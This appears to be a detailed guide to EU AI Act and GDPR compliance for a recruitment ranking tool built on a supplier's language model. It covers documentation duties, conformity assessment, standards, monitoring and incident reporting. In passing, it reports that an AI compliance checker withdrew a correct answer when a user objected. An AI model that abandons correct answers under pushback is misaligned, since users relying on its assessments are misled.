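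Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a supplier that makes its model available to a builder in the EU is the provider of the model, and the builder is the provider of the system. If the supplier instead releases the model outside the EU under a licence that clearly rules out its use on the EU market, a builder that still sells a product containing it in the EU also counts as the model's provider and takes on the supplier's duties.

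### What the supplier has to hand over

Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act has required makers of general-purpose AI models to give documentation to developers who build systems on them. The documentation must let those developers understand the model's capabilities and limits and meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture and licence. The acceptable use policy is worth reading first, because a supplier may prohibit some uses, such as screening job applicants.

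Annex XI has a longer list of required documentation, which includes design choices and training methods. The supplier is required to show this documentation, including its evaluation results, only if an authority asks for it. An authority inspecting a company's tool may therefore know more about the underlying model than the company does.

Since Annex XII is only a minimum, the company can ask for anything else it needs in order to comply:

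| The company needs to know | Annex XII | Further request |
|---|---|---|
| The longest CV the model can read | Maximum input size | None |
| What the model learned from | Type and origin of the data, and how the supplier curated it | Known gaps, such as little German text |
| How well the model reads German | Not listed | Evaluation results by language |
| When the model will change | Not listed | Dated versions and a notice period |

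The voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice includes a standard form for this documentation. Suppliers that sign the July 2025 version also agree to answer builders' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. A request that names the duty behind it, such as setting an accuracy threshold for German under Article 15, is harder to refuse than a request for everything. The supplier's signature does not prove that the ranking tool complies, however, since these codes give no presumption of conformity, according to the AI Omnibus.

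Suppliers of free and open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. According to the European Commission, a model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets people access, use, modify and redistribute it, so being downloadable is not enough.

### The supply agreement

From 2 December 2027, Article 25(4) will also require the software company and its supplier to specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the company needs to comply. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* shows that the AI Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things this requirement covers.

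The article exempts free and open-source components, but not general-purpose models. The developer of a free and open-source model may therefore need a written agreement with each builder that uses the model in a high-risk system, even if Article 53 does not require the developer to give builders documentation. It is hard to see how such agreements would work for a model that anyone can download anonymously.

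The Act also does not specify what the parties must share. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that a builder often has a contract with the cloud company that hosts a model but none with the model's developer. If an AI agent chooses a web service while running, the service's owner may not even know that a high-risk system is using it. Schnurr also warns that vague or excessive duties could lead suppliers to refuse customers who build high-risk systems.

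CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), which summarises this work, proposes sharing information through existing contracts and giving the most sensitive material only to regulators. This is workable, but the builder would not receive that material. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and members including Apple and Microsoft gave the project support or input. Both companies have an interest in limiting what suppliers must disclose.

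The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, but it had not done so when Punzi and colleagues wrote their paper. They mention sample clauses from the Society for Computers & Law and from a public procurement group as starting points. A software company with 150 staff will probably have to accept a large supplier's standard terms, so it should compare those terms before choosing a model. For the ranking tool, the most useful ones would:

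- give notice before the supplier changes or retires a version
- tell the company about newly discovered failures
- permit adversarial tests, which a supplier might otherwise treat as abuse and block
- oblige the supplier to help answer an authority's questions

### How a customer or reseller becomes the provider

A company further down the chain can take over the provider's duties without writing any software. Article 25(1) lists three ways:

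| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system | A recruitment agency sells the ranking tool under its own brand |
| Substantially modifying a high-risk system that stays high-risk | An employer replaces the tool's model and prompt with its own |
| Changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk | An employer uses a general office assistant to rank applicants |

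In the first case, a contract can allocate the duties differently. But Stephenson Harwood's *The roles of the provider and deployer in AI systems and models* (2024) stresses that roles generally depend on what a company does. An employer that rebuilds the tool therefore can't avoid the provider's role by calling itself a deployer.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new one. Since the AI Omnibus, this help explicitly includes sufficient technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider owes none of this help if it clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. An employer that turns an office assistant with this restriction into a ranking tool would have all the provider's duties and no right to this help.

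### When fine-tuning makes the builder a model provider

The software company also changes the model itself when fine-tuning it on past applications. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

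A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Suppose the original model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The company fine-tunes it on 11,000 applications of 1,500 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes about 50 million tokens. (The figures are illustrative.)

Original: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

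Threshold: a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³

Fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 2.4 × 10¹⁸

The company is below the threshold by a factor of 100,000. Its monthly retraining runs don't obviously add up towards the threshold, because each one starts again from the original model. If the company could neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the threshold would be a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

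The law firm CMS also concludes in *General-purpose AI models* that a builder that fine-tunes modestly is only a system provider. Compute is an imperfect measure, however. Technology's Legal Edge reports that fine-tuning on fairly small datasets has quickly changed what a model can do. The company should therefore keep the compute calculation with a short description of what the fine-tuned model can newly do, which should be easy to write for a model that now does little except score CVs.

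A builder that crossed the threshold would have to document only its modification and the data used for it. If the original model posed systemic risk, the builder would also have to notify the Commission and take on the extra duties for such models. Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, which is probably a mistake, since the document itself is dated 18 July 2025. It is still worth checking for a newer version before relying on the threshold.

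### Personal data on the supplier's servers

If the supplier hosts the model, it receives the text of every CV that the tool scores. The employer remains the controller, and the software company remains its processor. The supplier is normally a *sub-processor*, a processor that another processor engages.

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a software company that processes personal data for an employer to get the employer's written authorisation before engaging a model provider as a sub-processor. A general authorisation is enough if the company announces each new sub-processor in time for the employer to object. A developer might be able to switch providers by editing one line of configuration, but the company would first have to notify all its customers. The release process can enforce this by rejecting any version that sends data to an address outside an approved list.

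The software company must pass its own data protection obligations on to the supplier by contract, and it remains fully liable to the employer if the supplier breaches them. The contract must limit the supplier to documented instructions and cover confidentiality, security, audits, and the deletion or return of data. An engineer can check some of these terms in the service's settings, such as where the servers are, how long they keep the text and whether the supplier may train on it. A supplier that trained its own models on the CVs would become a controller, as the software company does when it trains on them. If the servers are outside the EU, the GDPR's rules on international transfers also apply.

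The tool's deletion test can't search the supplier's servers, so the company has to rely on the contract, a record of the settings and an auditor's report to show that copies there are deleted. These are weaker evidence than a test. The simplest remedy is a setting that stops the supplier from storing the text.

The software company is the controller for its own training, so if it fine-tunes the model on the supplier's servers, the supplier is its direct processor. The same supplier can therefore need separate instructions for scoring and training.

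The supplier may also have trained the original model on personal data unlawfully. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB expects a controller that deploys someone else's model to carry out an appropriate assessment of this. The controller should consider where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The assessment should be more detailed if the deployment poses greater risks to people. (If the model is anonymous, unlawful training should not normally affect its later use.)

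Every employer that uses the tool needs this assessment, but few could investigate a language model themselves. The software company can prepare one file for all of them containing the supplier's public summary of its training content, its answers to questions and a dated search for rulings against it. The supplier's statement that it complied with the GDPR is not enough by itself.

### A recruitment pipeline built on a supplier's model

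The recruitment toolkit by Punzi and colleagues shows where missing information causes trouble. Six of the co-authors work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, whose developers and compliance staff helped write the questions. The toolkit assumes a pipeline with five stages:

1. **Parsing** extracts facts from CVs and job descriptions.
2. **Representation learning** turns them into lists of numbers that software can compare.
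3. **Scoring** measures how well each applicant matches the job.
4. **Shortlisting** ranks the applicants by score.
5. **The final decision** is made by HR staff.

A language model can perform several of these stages in one call. This takes less code, but developers have fewer intermediate results to inspect when a score looks wrong.

This pipeline involves no further training, so under Article 10(6) the AI Act's data rules apply only to its test data. The ranking tool's fine-tuning data must also meet those rules. It is less clear whether the rules cover the text the supplier trained the original model on, which the software company cannot examine.

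The questions come with examples of suitable evidence, and some of that evidence is available only for open models:

| Question, in short | Evidence for any model | Extra evidence for an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Which features of a CV do you assume predict job performance? | Prompt templates, tests that remove one feature at a time | Analysis of each feature's importance inside the model |
| Can you see the whole computation, including the supplier's part? | The supplier's model card, reasons for the chosen metrics | The scoring algorithms |
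| Could a fault in an outside system cause errors in yours? | Version control, fallbacks, monitoring | Reports of tests for faults after a model change |

The last entry understates what a builder can do with a closed model, because the builder can run a fixed set of CVs through a hosted model too.

Punzi and colleagues conclude that neither Annex XII nor the code of practice gives builders enough information. Both leave suppliers wide discretion, and trade secrets can narrow disclosure further. Recruiters therefore have less information when they oversee the tool, which in turn affects applicants who ask for an explanation. The researchers argue that access to the more detailed Annex XI information would help builders comply.

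Builders see less information about a supplier's model than regulators do. But Annex IV requires a builder to document how it used, integrated or modified another company's tools, which it can do without the supplier's full design file. Training details also wouldn't show a software company whether its hiring tool finds qualified nurses who apply in German. The company needs its own tests for that, and it needs to hear about model changes to keep the results valid. Annex XII doesn't list notice of these changes among the information a supplier must provide.

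The analysis of these gaps compares legal texts and does not measure how suppliers respond to actual requests. There has been no user study of the toolkit, so it is unknown whether teams that answer its 488 questions produce better evidence, or how long answering them takes. The researchers list such studies as future work.

### What the builder can do alone

Four measures need little or no cooperation from the supplier:

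| Measure | What it provides | What it fails to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the whole system | Evidence of how the tool performs on its own task | Causes of errors, situations nobody tested, later versions |
| Pinning the model version | The same model from one day to the next | Faults already in that version, and its eventual retirement |
| Adding wrappers | Control over what enters and leaves the model | Scores that look plausible but are wrong |
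| Choosing an open-weight model | A copy that nobody else can change or withdraw | Undisclosed training data; the company must also host and secure the model |

*Pinning* means requesting a specific version of a model. Suppliers often offer a general name that points to the newest version and dated names that each point to a fixed version. If the ranking tool uses the general name, its model could change overnight, and the test results in the documentation would no longer describe the model in use.

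Even if the company uses a dated model name, the supplier might change a safety filter or the software that runs the model. To detect such changes, the company can score the same 50 invented applications every night. It first measures how much the scores normally vary. If they vary by up to 2 points, it can set an alert for any night when more than three scores move further than that. (These figures are illustrative.) The team can't identify what changed from this check, but it can use the alert to decide when to repeat the full tests.

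Pinning a model version only postpones a change, because suppliers retire old versions. If the accuracy, bias and security tests take six weeks, 30 days' notice of a retirement is too short. Whether replacing the model counts as a substantial modification is a separate legal question.

Once the supplier retires a model version, the company also can't rerun it to explain the score it gave a rejected applicant. The company could negotiate access to that version for as long as the employer keeps the applications, or calculate the explanation at the time of each automated rejection and store it with the application.

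A *wrapper* is ordinary code around the model. The ranking tool already has several wrappers, including the code that removes email addresses and the fallback to order of arrival. Another can reject any answer that isn't a number from 0 to 100. It would stop a score of 740 but not a score of 47 that should have been 74.

An open-weight model solves the retirement problem and keeps CVs off the supplier's servers. The company can also examine the model's internal calculations, although these are hard to interpret. Punzi and colleagues chose to study closed models partly because they had scored higher on earlier benchmarks. The company can check whether that difference matters for its own task by running both kinds of model through the 400-applicant recall test. If the open model passes, the closed model's higher score on general benchmarks is a weak reason to depend on a supplier.

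## Proving conformity and keeping it after release

From 2 December 2027, the software company can sell the ranking tool only if it has good test results, runs a quality management system, completes a conformity assessment, signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the tool. After release, it must keep the tool compliant through every retraining and report serious failures, sometimes within two days.

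### From quality management to registration

Article 17 of the AI Act requires a documented quality management system with 13 elements. Several require written procedures for work the engineers already do, such as testing, data management and the risk cycle. Others cover organisational matters, such as who approves modifications and who deals with the authorities. Release 5.4 has a test report showing that it passed the recall test, and the quality management system should show that nobody could have released it without that test. The company can check this by picking an old release at random and looking for its test report and signed approval.

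Under amendments by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, only small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises can use the simplified system. This can exclude a start-up with a large corporate shareholder. The Commission must issue guidelines on which elements a company may simplify.

Article 43 determines who assesses the system:

| System | Conformity assessment |
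|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, including recruitment | Internal control by the provider (Annex VI) |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | Internal control if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise an outside body (Annex VII) |
| Regulated products in Section A of Annex I | The procedure in the product's own safety law, with the AI Act's requirements added |

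The ranking tool takes the internal route. Under Annex VI, the software company carries out three checks:

1. The quality management system meets Article 17.
2. The technical documentation shows that the tool meets the high-risk requirements.
3. The development process and the plan for monitoring after release match the documentation.

The Act doesn't require an independent reviewer for these checks, but someone who didn't build the tool is more likely to find gaps. Under Annex VII, a notified body would audit the quality management system, examine the documentation and issue a certificate.

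The company then signs the EU declaration of conformity and takes sole responsibility for it. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must also state that it complies with the GDPR. But the GDPR regulates processing, and much of that depends on the employer. The company can support the statement only for what it controls, such as default settings and deletion, so the test reports for those functions belong in the file that supports the declaration.

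Software can carry a digital CE mark, for example on a page that users can reach from the main screen. Finally, the company registers itself and the tool in an EU database. A city council that uses the tool must also register its use, but a private employer does not have to.

### How harmonised standards work

The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a harmonised standard, and their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts it. National standards bodies comment and vote in a public enquiry. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the law and can cite it in the Official Journal. Once the standard is cited, a system that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the authorities then bear the burden of proving that the system does not comply. Providers may also prove compliance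 without following the standard.

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first such standard for the AI Act. Its draft failed the public enquiry that closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted a revised version on 12 July and that the Commission cited it on 14 October.

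The presumption of conformity covers only the provisions listed in the standard's Annex ZA, which matches the standard's clauses to the Act. CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), has clauses on changes, monitoring after release and serious incidents. Following those clauses cannot show that the ranking tool finds qualified nurses. A company could follow the whole standard and still sell a tool that breaches Article 15.

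The legal basis for applying the presumption to Article 17 is also in some doubt. Article 40(1) grants the presumption for the requirements on the system itself, and the European Commission's 2025 request for standards described it as covering Articles 9 to 15. However, the AI Omnibus added a paragraph to Article 40 that also mentions a presumption for providers' obligations, which include Article 17. Authorities will probably accept the presumption, but the company should keep its own evidence.

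### Where the other standards stand

In October 2026, the European Parliament's research service reported that all the other standards were still in development. The Commission's original deadline was April 2025, and CEN and CENELEC also missed the extended deadline of August 2025. These are the latest stages that public documents show:

| Subject | Draft | Latest stage found |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | With the Commission before public enquiry in February 2026; still in development in July |
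| Dataset quality | prEN 18284 | Under revision in February, due at the Commission by 15 June; still in development in July |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Same as dataset quality |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public enquiry from 28 May |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development in July |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 in February | About to go to the Commission in February |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public enquiry from 7 May |

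The part numbering of prEN 18229 changed during the year. In February, Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards body, showed Part 2 as covering transparency and had no separate entry for accuracy and robustness. A traceability table should therefore record a draft's title and date as well as its number.

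A standards catalogue lists 30 May 2027 as the expected publication date for the logging standard. If the Commission then takes three months to cite it, as it did for EN 18286, the company would have about three months left before its duties begin. The standard may come later, because its draft reached public enquiry 15 months after its due date. The company should plan to prove compliance without these standards and use any that arrive in time.

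The drafts are already useful as checklists. If a possible harm is irreversible, the logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. Losing a job opportunity may be irreversible, so the company should check whether its deletion periods are long enough. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, lists measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each attack named in Article 15. A provider that cannot reasonably use a technique may choose another if it justifies the choice in its documentation.

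### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

The software company may already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the European Commission has not cited the standard in the Official Journal. The Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system in the Act, so it requested EN 18286.

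CEN and CENELEC have also circulated ISO/IEC 42001 for adoption as a European standard, which could cause confusion. ETUC notes that they do not intend it to become a harmonised standard under the Act. Adding "EN" to its number would therefore not change its legal effect.

The draft of EN 18286 includes a table that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse procedures and look for gaps. An employer that receives the certificate from a seller should still ask for the declaration of conformity.

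### The dispute over value judgements

Under the AI Act, standards committees deal with questions of value as well as the technical matters they have long settled, such as the dimensions of plugs. For example, the draft risk management standard contains methods for judging whether the remaining risk to fundamental rights is acceptable.

Critics object that the people affected have little say in these decisions. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, raised concerns with the European Ombudsman about JTC 21's transparency and choice of experts. In 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked to discuss with the Commission whether it could legally require more transparency from the standards bodies. ETUC (2026) complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. Because national bodies cast the votes, ETUC would need experts in 34 of them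 to have full influence.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) defends the public enquiry as open to all national members and stakeholders. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC reports that its experts helped shape EN 18286 from the beginning. The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard, and national bodies can stop a draft, as the failed vote on EN 18286 shows.

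The decision to accelerate the work weakens this defence. If an enquiry is positive, CEN-CENELEC will skip the formal vote and address the comments in the next version. The Commission could therefore cite the text unchanged even if a trade union had raised a valid objection, and the authorities would then bear the burden of proof.

But if standards left out value judgements, the software company would decide what risk to applicants is acceptable, without having to consult a trade union. The critics have a better case for widening access to the standards committees than for keeping such questions away from them.

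### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

A provider can therefore avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance. Article 43(4) confirms this for systems that continue to learn after release, if the technical documentation describes the changes. Even if monthly retraining does not count as continuing to learn, the general definition excludes planned changes. "We may update the model" is too vague, because it gives a reviewer nothing to assess. A better plan might read (the details are illustrative):

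> Each month we fine-tune the same version of the language model on applications from the same sources, using the same fields. We release the fine-tuned model only if it meets the test plan's limits for recall, bias, stability and security. Otherwise we keep using the previous one.

Three changes to the ranking tool lead to different answers:

| Change | Planned? | Effect | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
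| Monthly retraining | Yes | All results within the limits | No |
| New model version from the supplier | No | Applicants with career breaks do worse | Yes |
| Use for promotions | No | New intended purpose | Yes |

In April, the retrained model finds 374 of the 400 qualified applicants in the test, two more than required, and passes the other tests. The company releases it and updates the documentation. The May version finds only 369, so the April version stays in use. Lowering the threshold to release the May version would fall outside the plan, and the company would have to assess the change afresh.

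The supplier retires the original language model, and the company fine-tunes its successor. Recall rises to 95%. But when a cover letter mentions a career break, the number of pairs in which only the CV without the gap reaches the shortlist rises from 14 to 31 out of 200. The managing director accepted the remaining risk based on the old figure, so the change affects compliance with Article 9 even though accuracy has improved. The company has to reduce the effect before release and then complete a new assessment.

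If every result had stayed within the limits, the company could have argued that the change did not affect compliance. The Act doesn't define how large an effect must be to count. A new assessment would still be safer and fairly cheap, since the company has to repeat the tests anyway and internal control adds only the company's own review and a new declaration. A biometric provider that uses a notified body would pay much more for a new assessment.

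Using the tool for promotions would change its purpose, so it would need a new conformity assessment whatever the test results. Annex III also covers promotion decisions, so the tool would stay high-risk, but most of the existing evidence would no longer apply. The tool would now judge performance reviews, and tests on job applications would not show whether it does that well. Before using the new version, employers would have to inform the affected staff and their representatives and reopen their data protection impact assessments.

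An employer that uploads performance reviews to the existing tool breaches its duty to follow the instructions. It is less clear whether the employer also becomes the provider, because it has changed only how it uses the system.

### Tools sold before December 2027

The grace rule for older systems covers tools first sold before 2 December 2027 until the provider makes "significant changes" to their design. The AI Omnibus's recitals also refer to a design that "remains unchanged", so it is unclear whether small changes end that coverage.

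Monthly retraining is a particular problem for a company that first sold its tool in November 2027. It had no initial conformity assessment in which to plan later changes, so it can't rely on such a plan to protect the January version. It could argue that retraining changes the parameters but not the design, but no court has considered this. A company that wants to use the grace period should keep a dated description of the design and compare every release with it.

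### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for the plan by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU removed the Commission's power to make the template compulsory, so the provider can design its own plan.

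The ten random applications per vacancy provide a useful measure. Suppose an employer's recruiters read 500 of the 19,000 applications below the shortlist in a year and find 3 qualified applicants. This suggests that the tool missed about 114 (3/500 × 19,000). If 700 of the 1,000 shortlisted applicants were qualified, recall was about 700/814, or 86%, which is below the required 90%. (The figures are illustrative.)

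But 3 is a small number, so the 95% interval for recall is wide, from about 68% to 97%, and one employer's data cannot show whether the tool has got worse. If ten such employers share their totals and find 30 qualified applicants in 5,000, the estimate is still 86%, but the interval narrows to about 81% to 90%, which justifies an investigation. The monitoring plan should therefore require employers to send totals, without names or CVs, and set an alert on the combined result.

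### Deadlines for reporting

A *serious incident* under the AI Act is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. For the ranking tool, unlawful discrimination is the most likely case. The GDPR separately defines a *personal data breach* as a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it.

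| Event | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | Provider to the market surveillance authority where it happened | Immediately after establishing a likely link to the system, and within 15 days of awareness |
| Death | Same | Within 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Same | Within 2 days |
| Personal data breach | Controller to the data protection authority | Within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
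| Personal data breach at a processor | Processor to controller | Without undue delay |
| Personal data breach with a likely high risk | Controller to the people affected | Without undue delay |

A widespread infringement is roughly unlawful conduct that harms people in several member states. One faulty release can reach employers in Germany, Austria and the Netherlands on the same day, so the company should design its process for 2 days rather than 15. The period can also start when the deployer becomes aware, so employers need a contact who answers at weekends.

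The company can turn the deadlines into requirements with its own, shorter limits (again illustrative):

| Requirement | Time limit |
|---|---|
| An alert reaches the on-call engineer, and the tool records the time | 15 minutes |
| An engineer and a lawyer check for both a serious incident and a data breach | 4 hours |
| The team suspends deletion of the relevant logs and saves the faulty version | 4 hours |
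| Affected employers receive the known facts | 12 hours |
| The responsible manager sends any report due under the two-day rule | 36 hours |

Both laws allow an incomplete first report. Until the provider has informed the authorities, Article 73 of the AI Act prohibits investigations that alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Instead of repairing the fault at once, the team can hide the scores, return to order of arrival and preserve the faulty version.

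One failure can lead to two notification deadlines under the GDPR. Suppose an engineer confirms on Friday at 21:00 that an outsider has copied applications from both the live tool and the training store. The software company is the controller for the training store, so it has until Monday at 21:00 to notify the authority. It is a processor for the live applications, and it informs the employer on Saturday at 09:00. The EDPB considers a controller aware once its processor has informed it, so the employer has until Tuesday at 09:00.

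The proposed GDPR amendments would extend the 72-hour deadline for reporting a personal data breach to 96 hours, so the deadline should be a setting in the alerting software. The authority's address should also be a setting, because serious incident reports would go to the AI Office instead of a national authority if the language model's supplier bought the software company.

The team can test the process with an unannounced drill on a Friday evening, planting a fake breach that involves invented applicants and recording when each step happens. The drill passes if the employer's contact confirms receipt within 12 hours, not counting automatic replies, and a draft report is ready within 36 hours.

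## How development teams do this work, and what tools add

Studies find that companies preparing for the AI Act automate very little of the work. Tools can do some of it, but how far a team can trust them depends heavily on the task.

### Preparation inside companies

Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, interviewed ten experts, half from industry and half from universities, and then surveyed 15 people online. Fourteen of the 15 respondents called the AI Act at least "rather important" for their organisation or projects. Only one reported that their organisation had fully implemented its internal requirements and was monitoring them. Six relied on checklists, tables or wiki pages. None had compliance checks in their *build pipeline*, the chain of automatic steps that turns code into a release.

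Seven respondents reported spending less than ten hours a month on mapping and checking legal duties. Those who made a forecast expected this time to increase markedly once the Act fully applies. One said the main challenge was finding capacity for the Act alongside daily delivery work. Test data was also scarce. Companies had plenty of customer data, but consent rules and contracts often prevented them from reusing it. Wang and Groth's interviewees also described fragmented records.

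With 15 respondents, each person accounts for almost 7 percentage points. Even a random sample of 15 with no automated checks would be compatible with up to about 18% of organisations having them. This sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through their own networks, mailing lists and social media. Respondents were probably more interested in the Act than most, so other companies may be less prepared. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), which also draws on industry interviews, reports that many companies deal with AI risks only when problems arise.

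### A guideline for agile teams

Many developers work in *sprints*, cycles of two or three weeks that end with a review. The AI Act doesn't specify where its duties fit into this routine. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (Schrader, Schön and colleagues, 2026) rates all 113 of the Act's articles by their technical, normative and organisational relevance to a team. It then matches the most relevant articles with known problems of agile teams that use AI, and reduces the result to 12 items. Each item belongs in something teams already have, such as the Definition of Done, a list of conditions work must meet before the team calls it finished.

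Eleven practitioners rated the items from 1 to 5 for understandability, relevance and feasibility, and then gave interviews. Most medians were 4, and regular human review of AI output had a median of 5 on all three. Documenting AI's influence on work products had a median of 3 for feasibility and received the only "strongly disagree" in the study. Practitioners liked the principle but doubted that teams without an established way of recording AI's influence could manage the effort.

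Discussing regulatory changes in retrospectives, where a team reviews how it has worked, scored 3 for both relevance and feasibility. One manager objected that such topics need coordination across the organisation. The objection is fair because a development team can't decide alone what level of accuracy its company will defend to an authority.

The guideline also doesn't clearly distinguish building an AI system from using AI to build software, as two interviewees noticed. The item on documenting AI's influence cites Articles 11 and 13, which require technical documentation and instructions for high-risk systems. They don't require a team that writes payroll software with a coding assistant to record what the assistant wrote. This item, the least feasible in the guideline, may therefore go well beyond what the law requires.

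The item on human review has the opposite problem. It cites Article 14, which requires that recruiters be able to oversee the ranking tool's scores. But the item is about developers reviewing code from an AI assistant, which is ordinary quality control. The team could follow it and still release a ranking tool that recruiters can't override.

Three items cite Article 57, which covers regulatory sandboxes, where a provider develops or tests a system under a plan agreed with an authority. A provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the Act. Schrader and colleagues acknowledge that sandboxes are voluntary and involve an authority, but they instruct teams in their item to deploy AI systems in "sandbox environments before productive use". Most developers would take that to mean a test server. Using a test server is good practice, but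 no authority supervises it and it doesn't protect the provider from fines.

The guideline works better as a reminder of where to put requirements than as a source of them. For example, the software company's Definition of Done could include its rule on when a new feature needs a fresh classification.

### What online checkers leave out

Compliance checkers are websites where users enter details about an AI system and learn which duties apply to it. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* examined 12 of them. The researchers entered six scenarios, including a CV-screening tool, into the eight checkers that use questionnaires and got 48 reports.

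Ten of the 12 checkers cover banned practices and high-risk classification, but only four or five cover each of Articles 9 to 15. The six questionnaires in which each answer determines the next question cover none of those articles. A company could learn from one of these questionnaires that its ranking tool is high-risk, but not that it needs logs or a risk management system.

The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Of 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", 168 gave no instruction that a user could carry out. Four of the eight questionnaires did not establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer, although the two have different duties.

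No checker tested whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. This matters because even employees assessing their own systems struggled with legal terms in the Siemens study of a classification questionnaire. Some checkers also misstate the law. One treats all real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban covers its use for law enforcement in public places. A chatbot checker running on GPT-4o wrongly classed a system as banned, while the same checker running on GPT-5 correctly classed it as high-risk. In another conversation, a checker withdrew a wrong answer after the user objected, so a provider hoping for a lower risk class could object to a correct answer and get it withdrawn too.

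The researchers recorded which articles each checker covers but did not establish the correct legal answer for every report. They selected the tools in September 2025, and some may have improved since. The most popular one had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, so its mistakes could affect many companies. A checker is a reasonable place to start if a company saves its answers and has someone review the result.

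### Language models that read the law

Language models can also draft requirements from the legal text. In *From Regulation to Requirements*, researchers at Tata Consultancy Services used GPT-5 to identify clauses that imply something software must do, then write the requirements and a plain explanation of each. They tested this on all 398 clauses of the GDPR and 574 of the AI Act. The F1 score for identifying the clauses was 0.82 for the GDPR and 0.78 for the AI Act. F1 combines missed clauses and false alarms into one figure with a maximum of 1.

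Most of the errors behind those averages were clauses wrongly flagged as relevant. The published figures imply that the model found every relevant clause in the AI Act but flagged about 249 clauses, of which 113 (45%) implied no software requirement. For the GDPR, it missed about six clauses and wrongly flagged 61 out of about 167. A team would therefore get a nearly complete list of relevant clauses, mixed with many irrelevant ones.

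Six requirements engineers without legal training rated the 1,091 resulting requirements out of 5. Completeness averaged 4.60 for the GDPR and 4.45 for the AI Act, but correctness averaged only 3.74 and 3.54. Exceptions and cross-references caused many of the errors. One requirement was for the system to "respect the conditions referred to in paragraphs 2 and 4", which a tester can't use. The model missed 36 of 232 cross-references in the GDPR and 44 of 350 in the AI Act. Breaux and Antón's manual method guards against missed references by leaving a marked gap at each one.

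The explanations scored above 4.9 for clarity, and the raters found every one plausible, including those attached to poor requirements. This is a risk because reviewers are more likely to approve a wrong requirement if it comes with a clear, plausible reason. In a separate survey, 25 practitioners understood the requirements better with the explanations, and all would use the tool as a starting point. Those results don't show whether they would notice a wrong requirement.

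A company with existing software has to work in reverse and find the provisions that its requirements relate to. *Classifier or Prompt* (Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2025) compared 310 requirements with 26 provisions of the GDPR. With a carefully structured prompt, GPT-4o found 84% of the correct links. Its F2 score, which penalises missed links more than false ones, was 61%. These figures imply that roughly seven in ten of the links it suggested were wrong.

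This can still save time, because an analyst checks two or three provisions per requirement instead of 26. The missing 16% are the bigger problem, since a team won't know to revisit those requirements when the law or its interpretation changes. Many links are hard to find because the requirement and the provision use different words. For example, "I want to stop receiving notifications" is about withdrawing consent but doesn't mention consent. A specialised classifier that outperformed other methods on US health privacy requirements found only 15% of the links in the GDPR set.

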